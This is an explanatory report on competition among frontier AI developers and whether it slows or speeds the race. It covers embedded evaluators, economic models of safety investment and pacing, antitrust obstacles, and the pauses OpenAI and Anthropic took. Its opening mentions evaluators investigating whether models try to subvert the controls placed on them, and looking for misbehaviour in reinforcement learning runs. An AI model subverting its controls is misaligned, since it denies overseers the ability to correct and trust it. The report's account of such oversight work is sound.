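OpenAI's version is also narrower than the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study how models work internally.

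Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and is glad the programme exists, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

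The gap points to a general weakness in the race to the top. A job candidate can easily find out that a company has embedded evaluators, but learning which documents the evaluators can read takes much more work. A rival may therefore win back much of the reputation with a weaker version of the practice. However, Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which makes a weaker version easier to recognise.

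Competition also limits Anthropic's programme. On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up AI research there. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. That may be a good reason, since helping rivals go faster could make everybody less safe, but outsiders still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

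### Choice and the danger of a single winner

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that commercial "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

The first two claims are the standard case for competitive markets. A company without rivals can put off improvements or raise prices because its customers have nowhere else to go. When customers can leave, the company has to fix what annoys them. Several developers can also serve different needs. A hospital might want a cautious model that often refers questions to a doctor, while a novelist might find the same model frustrating.

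Competition is itself a safety measure if it keeps power from concentrating in one company. Altman had already named concentrated power as one of two main dangers in September, alongside losing control of AI, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. A company with by far the most capable models could decide who used them and for what, and nobody else would have comparable AI to resist it with.

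The racing models largely leave out the danger of concentrated power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no competitors would take every precaution, and its success counts as a good outcome regardless of what it then does with its power. Limiting the number of competitors, as Dziuda suggests, might therefore reduce the danger of a race while increasing the danger of concentrated power. But competition keeps power spread out only while several developers stay close to the front. If one of them can win outright, the race ends in the concentration of power that OpenAI hopes to prevent.

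OpenAI doesn't think rivalry is enough. Its essay treats the commercial view of AI as one of three, alongside a national view and a human view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability.

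### Competing to have fewer accidents

OpenAI's argument leaves open how much safety a competitive market would produce. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works this out for a simple market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which could damage an agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

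The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on, which makes the model safer for every firm.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, which helps only that firm.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and customer demand sets the prices.

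A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (safety data)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures the extra cost of accidents when training is imperfect, and β measures how quickly that extra cost falls as data accumulates. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.

The provider's data counts for less than a firm's own because it is less relevant to the firm's business. Tsoy counts n examples from the provider as n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own.

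Each firm adds data until one more example would cost more than it saves. Its target for the total is

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of an example and A is how much profit the firm gains when its cost per sale falls slightly. If the provider's data already meets the target, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference. Extra safety work by the provider can therefore replace some of the firms' work, but it never reduces the total.

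Competition affects safety because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. For example, if one of five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) cuts its costs alone and sells 7 more units, each of its four rivals sells 1 fewer. If all five make the same cut, each gains 7 units from its own cut and loses 4 to its rivals' cuts, for a net gain of 3.

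A firm acting for itself invests more than firms maximising the industry's profit would, because it counts the whole 7 and they would count only the 3. If β is 1, it aims for about 53 percent more safety data than they would.

Developers in the racing models have much the same incentive as travel agencies in Tsoy's market. Each competitor tries to gain an advantage over the others, and their efforts largely cancel out. A developer gains an advantage by skipping precautions, while a travel agency gains one by having fewer accidents, because accidents cost it money.

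The extra safety investment isn't necessarily wasted. Industry profit doesn't include what customers gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. When Tsoy's measure includes those gains, the five firms in this example invest slightly too little. If their products were much more alike, they would invest too much even by that measure. But the measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the extra safety might still be worthwhile.

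Adding competitors doesn't always make the product safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. With enough firms, total safety investment can rise again. The provider's data helps all of them, so having many customers can make it worthwhile for the provider to do all the safety work itself.

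The provider may still invest too little, because it pays for all its safety data but receives only part of the benefit. In Tsoy's main version, accidents cost the firms money but have no direct cost to the provider. The provider gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model, and it has already paid for the data when it negotiates the fees. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider receives half of what the extra safety is worth to the firms.

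If ρ is 0.5 and the firms still add their own data, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize everyone's combined profit. The firms would together pay more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for its rivals' benefit. The chatbots are just as safe because the firms fill the gap with their own data, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the firms add no data, any shortfall in the provider's work makes the chatbots less safe.

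Per-token fees further weaken the provider's incentive, because they raise the cost of each sale and let the provider capture less of the value of a safer model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, so this effect may matter in practice.

In Tsoy's main model, competing customers have a reason to want safer AI, but the model has only one provider, so it does not show that competing frontier developers would supply it. The model still supports the race to the top, because customers who want fewer accidents are one source of the pressure that Amodei describes.

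The result also covers only everyday errors, such as bad advice and toxic language. The cost formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more safety data and that firms pay for their accidents. To solve the model, Tsoy also assumes that the penalty for skipping extra safety training is small compared with the firms' business. The danger of a catastrophe is mostly a hazard externality, and a catastrophe would probably violate all three assumptions. Developers may have no earlier cases to learn from, most victims may never have dealt with the firm, and the damage could exceed what the firm could pay.

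### Does a careful company have to lead?

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (26 November 2026, updated 1 December), he credits the company with good intentions but thinks they are part of the problem.

If employees believe that Anthropic will handle powerful AI better than its rivals, they have "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind would give influence to somebody worse. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capability research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

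Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that he says Anthropic dropped because of competitive pressure. Anthropic removed a commitment to unilaterally pause capability work under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a provider doesn't keep a business customer's data. If he is right about the reason for that reversal, customers do not always push a developer towards the safer practice.

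Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts OpenAI, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. This distrust could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more a rival minds losing, the fewer precautions a leader with a given lead can take and still win. A company that expects its rivals to be reckless, or to misuse their success, has more reason to mind losing.

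The letter also credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency, embedding evaluators, delaying a training run and moving researchers to safety work. But Zarkesh judges that these benefits don't clearly outweigh the harm. In his view, Anthropic has pushed the frontier forward, put more pressure on OpenAI and Google, helped Chinese developers who train their models on its models' answers, and made cooperation harder.

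Zarkesh saw Anthropic's decisions from the inside, so his account of how its employees justify staying ahead deserves some weight. His judgement of Anthropic's overall effect is much less certain, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without the company. Some rivals may also be less careful, even if it is convenient for Anthropic to believe so.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Business Insider, as cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei offers a defence of sorts, conceding that leading speeds up the field but maintaining that the strategy has worked anyway. He also writes that a company can start a race to the top without being in front, which seems to be the most helpful point for Zarkesh.

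Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly, and he thinks OpenAI has made a good start. On 22 November, it published figures on how well its models predict text, with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. AI companies usually guard these figures closely because they reveal the pace of progress. Zarkesh calls the decision "a true olive branch", but acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position. If Anthropic published the same figures, that would be some evidence for a race to the top, led by OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

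## The case that only a rule binding every developer slows the race

OpenAI published its figures with no promise that other developers would follow. Slowing down without such a promise would probably hurt it much more than publishing did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed a petition on pacing, wants the companies to "coordinate to slow down".

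On this view, a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival, and only a rule binding every developer changes what each gains from speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this argument numerically. Its inputs are hypothetical, not estimates of any company's abilities or of the real danger, so the results mainly show which assumptions matter.

### What a month of delay is worth

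Gan puts three developers into the same scenario as before, which takes eighteen months at full speed and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. Each gives a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety research and decides only how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

The danger comes from two sources. Having a powerful model in use carries some risk every month. Training a stronger one adds risk with each step, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

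danger per month = (risk of the current model + risk per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to the stock of knowledge. That cuts the danger at every later stage to e^(−1.03), or about 36 percent, of what it would otherwise have been.

Delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also exposes everyone for longer to the models that already exist. In Gan's scenario, the benefit is usually larger than the harm.

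H is the total of the monthly danger over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If another month of delay lowers H by 0.01, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by about 1 percent of its previous value, so Gan says that month is worth 1 percent. When developers put half their compute into capability research, another month is worth 8.3 percent and would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Each extra month is worth less as development slows, because less danger remains to be removed.

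### Three hurdles

How long developers wait depends on how much they lose by waiting another month. Under a common rule they all finish a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes. They lose only through impatience, which Gan sets at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. They accept another month if it is worth at least that much.

Now suppose each developer decides for itself, but speed has no effect on who wins. A developer that waits alone still loses 0.25 percent, but its wait achieves only a third as much because its system creates a third of the industry's danger. It will therefore wait only if the month's value is at least 0.75 percent, since a third of that value must cover the 0.25 percent loss. The hazard externality causes this increase in the threshold.

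The last step adds a prize for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning it against a rival by about 1.08. Three evenly matched developers each have a one-in-three chance, and if one waits a month while the others go ahead, its chance falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times the rest of a developer's value. If that rest is 1, a developer's expected value is 1 + 3/3 = 2, and waiting lowers it by 1.7 percent of 3, or about 0.05, which is 2.5 percent of the total.

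With impatience included, the month costs 2.75 percent. The developer still counts only a third of the benefit, so the month has to be worth three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. For any number of developers,

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is monthly impatience (0.25 percent), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (a half, with three developers).

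Developers slow down until another month is worth no more than their hurdle, which gives these outcomes:

| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

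On Gan's figures, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, mainly because the developer is much more likely to survive to receive it. But the rule would limit capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is close to stopping it altogether. If the rule could delay the final AI by at most twelve months, the best limit would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

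The number of developers also matters. With two, the hurdle falls to 5.0 percent, they put 11 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6 percent, they put all their compute except the safety share into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan also assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total danger stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds danger of its own, each may race less hard, but the total danger still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

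In the model, the share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on whether the prize or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing both lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the prize first lowers it to 12 percent, which accounts for 91 percent of the total drop. Removing the externality first, so that each developer counts all the danger its own research adds, lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total drop. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

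### When only one developer slows down

If one of the three developers alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which achieves 27 percent of the reduction that binding all three would. Milder restraint does about as well in proportion, with one developer at 10 percent producing 30 percent of the benefit of a 10 percent rule for all.

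A drop from 75 to 57 percent is still large, and anyone who thought the scenario realistic would have good reason to want it. But the other two developers would finish about four years earlier, which would cut the developer's chance of the prize from one in three to about 1 percent. Even counting its better odds of survival, the developer would end up roughly a fifth worse off than in the race.

A joint pledge without enforcement would fail for the same reason. At the slow pace, another month is worth only 0.25 percent, while each developer's own hurdle is 8.3 percent, so each would gain by speeding up. Rivals sometimes slow down partway when one developer does, but if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a developer's value, they would respond to modest restraint by going slightly faster.

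Requiring more safety research without limiting the pace would leave a high risk of catastrophe. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racing developers would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Developers would also offset some of the benefit of better safety methods by speeding up. If they learned 25 percent more from safety research each month, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but it would be 66 percent at the speed they would choose.

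If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, the race would slow as much as it would under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a developer win the prize. The hazard externality would also disappear. A developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as it would bring forward its own in a private race, and would add a third of the danger, so each developer would face the same trade-off between earlier arrival and danger as the whole industry. Total research would settle at 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

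Real open-source releases are a long way from this ideal because they come out late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals.

### How much the scenario decides

The eighteen months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then set the effect of a head start at the level that would make them do so. The 8.3 percent hurdle is therefore partly a result of that assumption. The calculation does show that if developers race this hard in the face of this much danger, something other than impatience and the hazard externality must explain more than nine-tenths of the hurdle.

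The prize explains less when the starting danger is lower. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize's average share of that drop falls to 44 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers would race at least this hard even with no prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but thinks the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a general estimate.

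The effect of a head start also matters a great deal. If it were half as strong, developers would put only 8 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers, what the public gains from faster progress, and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. The model's common rule is the one that suits the developers best, and a government might want a faster or slower one.

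### Could rivals slow down without a rule?

Each developer in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Real companies watch each other and react, which could make voluntary restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that possibility with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never start again.

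A safety threshold represents the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but if it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means advancing at top speed, while pacing means rising with the threshold.

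Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. When both firms race, each gains α from its own extra progress and loses β from the other's. If the danger is below that net gain, both firms do better by racing even when they could trust each other to pace, so pacing breaks down. A firm whose rival will race regardless would lose the full α by slowing down. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, even this firm does better by slowing for a while, so a race with both always at top speed can't last.

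Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one example from the paper, a firm with a small lead pauses to let its rival catch up. If both then pace, they stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

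Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. In a further version of their analysis, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new model stays secret until release. A firm can then stop pacing without its rival noticing, and by the time the rival reacts, the firm has a lead it can keep.

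With the same values, constant danger above the threshold and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.34. Cheating is also worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately, but its value rises towards 0.42 the longer the rival takes to notice. Firms will therefore keep pacing if the delay is short, but not if it is long. They can keep pacing despite any delay if the danger is high enough, but no amount of openness will make them pace if it is too low.

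Two firms that recognize the danger and can see each other's progress might slow down without a binding rule, which weakens the claim that only such a rule can slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before release. But the industry has more than two firms, and even in the model both firms may still race, however short the delay in seeing each other's progress. A law could still help by convincing each company that the others will slow down.

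### What companies have proposed and signed

In September, Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and would consider how to verify compliance.

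Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. The shared standards and limit on superintelligence that OpenAI has called for would also require the companies to act together.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. The fear is that each model will help build the next faster than people can check it.

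Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

So far the companies have jointly signed only September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of checks:

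1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord sets no penalties, doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

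In Gan's model, developers' freedom to choose their own speed determines the outcome. The audits may reduce danger by improving safety work, but each developer still gains just as much from speeding up. The Accord's text raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law, which would make the checks compulsory but still not limit speed.

### Why developers can't simply agree

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. If the main suppliers of a product all promised to delay the next version, customers would wait longer for a better product, and a court might treat the promise much like an agreement to restrict supply. The companies might be acting for safety, but a cartel could also claim that motive.

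Antitrust risk can discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources, even when the cooperation is clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the most acute case. It quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. A company can delay its own product without consulting anybody, but an offer to delay only if its rivals do too starts to look like the beginning of an agreement.

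US antitrust law leaves some room for competitors to cooperate. Justice Department guidance cited by Gan applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan thinks the law could separate safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring says even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

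Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that set the pace directly would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The Lawfare article calls for policymakers to give safety cooperation clearer protection.

Either remedy would probably need Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

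### Who would write the rule

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, doubts that the companies need a rule. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather discipline developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than through government approval.

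On the first point, a developer that slows alone in Gan's model does reduce the danger, but it bears nearly all the losses from slowing while its rivals share the benefit. Liability could in principle correct this by making each developer pay for the danger it creates. However, a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts or destroys it. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

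Sacks also disagrees about the danger. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears are "becoming a panic". If he is right, the case for a common rule is much weaker, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing little enough danger would do better to race even if they could trust each other.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But he thinks all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which he describes as the company winning the race. He also thinks Anthropic would revise the proposals if they hindered it.

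Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and he expects the arrangement to fail without that threat. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

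These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from designing the rule, but they don't show that a rule is unnecessary. Karpf himself wants stronger government enforcement and points to the powers of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. If governments required embedded evaluators, as Amodei has called for, that would supply some of the enforcement Karpf finds missing.

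In his November essay, he also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection might be expected to want the opposite. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also hold back the leading company and give those behind it time to catch up. Anthropic might still gain if it found the required testing cheaper than smaller rivals did. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

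### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they kept racing while American companies slowed down, the American industry would be in much the same position as the single careful developer in Gan's model. The danger would fall by less than the law's supporters hoped, and a Chinese developer might win the race.

Amodei takes this seriously because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, he replies that the US has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. One of those ways is export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China over safety, and he welcomes a recent White House step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

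The two policies may work against each other, because a government that suspects the US of using safety to protect its lead has less reason to slow down. But a lead only helps if someone uses it to slow down. The size of the American lead therefore limits how long a domestic rule could slow US developers, unless China slowed down too.

### Whether the proposed rule is strong enough

Some critics object that Amodei's waiting period would barely slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how fast AI could improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". The effect is small because researchers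 carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

In Gan's scenario, if all developers halved their capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute, they would gain a delay of about four months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. The comparison is only a rough guide because the two models differ so much, but it suggests that a rule binding every developer can still leave most of the danger in place.

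Stricter domestic rules might not be enough either. The worked example behind Gan's 75 percent figure also includes a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's AI and the government caps that risk. The AI Futures Project put the chance of catastrophe under that regime at about 40 percent.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he expects benefits from AI and believes it can be built safely.

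## Does a developer that slows down or stumbles lose ground?

The case for a common rule assumes that a developer loses ground if it slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without one, so their experience gives some evidence of how much ground a developer loses.

A developer can lose ground in capability, meaning how good its best model is compared with its rivals' best, or in share of customers or revenue. It can also gain a lot in one of these and very little in another. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Its prospectus gives $16.28 billion for the half-year, so its first-quarter revenue was at most about $4.8 billion.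 Anthropic therefore went from at least 15 percent behind OpenAI in revenue in one quarter to more than 70 percent ahead in the next.

Anthropic's lead in customers was much smaller. Among the American businesses whose spending Ramp tracks, 41 percent paid Anthropic in May and 39 percent paid OpenAI.

### When a pause costs the lead

A lead in capability is easiest to think about as a length of time. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, so that B reaches each level of capability three months after A does. If A stops all research for six weeks while B carries on, A's lead falls to about six weeks, but A is still in front. It would have to stop for more than three months to fall behind. Slowing down costs less than stopping:

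remaining lead = lead − (1 − speed) × length of the slowdown

Speed here means A's pace during the slowdown as a share of its normal pace. If A ran at half speed for two weeks, it would lose one week of its lead, provided B didn't change its pace in response.

A delay shorter than the lead can still reduce sales, because customers see progress only when a new model comes out. Suppose A and B each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model beats the other company's last one. Each company then has the best model on the market half the time. If A slips by six weeks and never makes up the time, its models are the best for only six weeks of each six-month cycle. Customers who always buy the best model would then buy from A a quarter of the time instead of half, while customers who rarely switch would hardly notice the delay.

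Estimates of how close the real developers are depend partly on judgement. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that frontier companies in the US are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the second estimate is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail. Both figures are upper limits, so the usual gaps may be smaller.

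On those figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. A leading American company could therefore delay that long without a Chinese developer overtaking it, but it might lose first place to an American rival.

Any estimate of the gap in months also depends on which skills and which models people compare. A developer can be ahead at writing software but behind at something else, and the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. Amodei has inside knowledge, but he used his estimate to show how much Anthropic was giving up.

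### Slowdowns that developers chose

The longest known delay came before Anthropic had a product. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for "roughly six months" because the technology was so new that it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, so the delay probably began around September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November, and it reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

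This is the best candidate for a slowdown that put a developer at a lasting disadvantage. Anthropic held back a working model while the market for chat assistants was forming, and OpenAI still has a far larger consumer audience. But nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. And despite the delay, Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue less than four years later, mostly by selling to businesses.

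Anthropic showed a different kind of restraint in 2026 when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei calls this model the most emblematic sign that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity and could disrupt finance, infrastructure and national security. A company that restricts a release gives up sales but can keep using the model in its own research, so it loses little or no rank in capability. Its rivals may not gain much either unless they have something comparable to sell. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

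OpenAI's slowdown in August happened in stages. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra, its forthcoming model, wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week stop in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so some capability research had to wait longer.

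The pause affected researchers much more than customers. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. According to 刘, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, and so many people were using it that the company was short of computing capacity.

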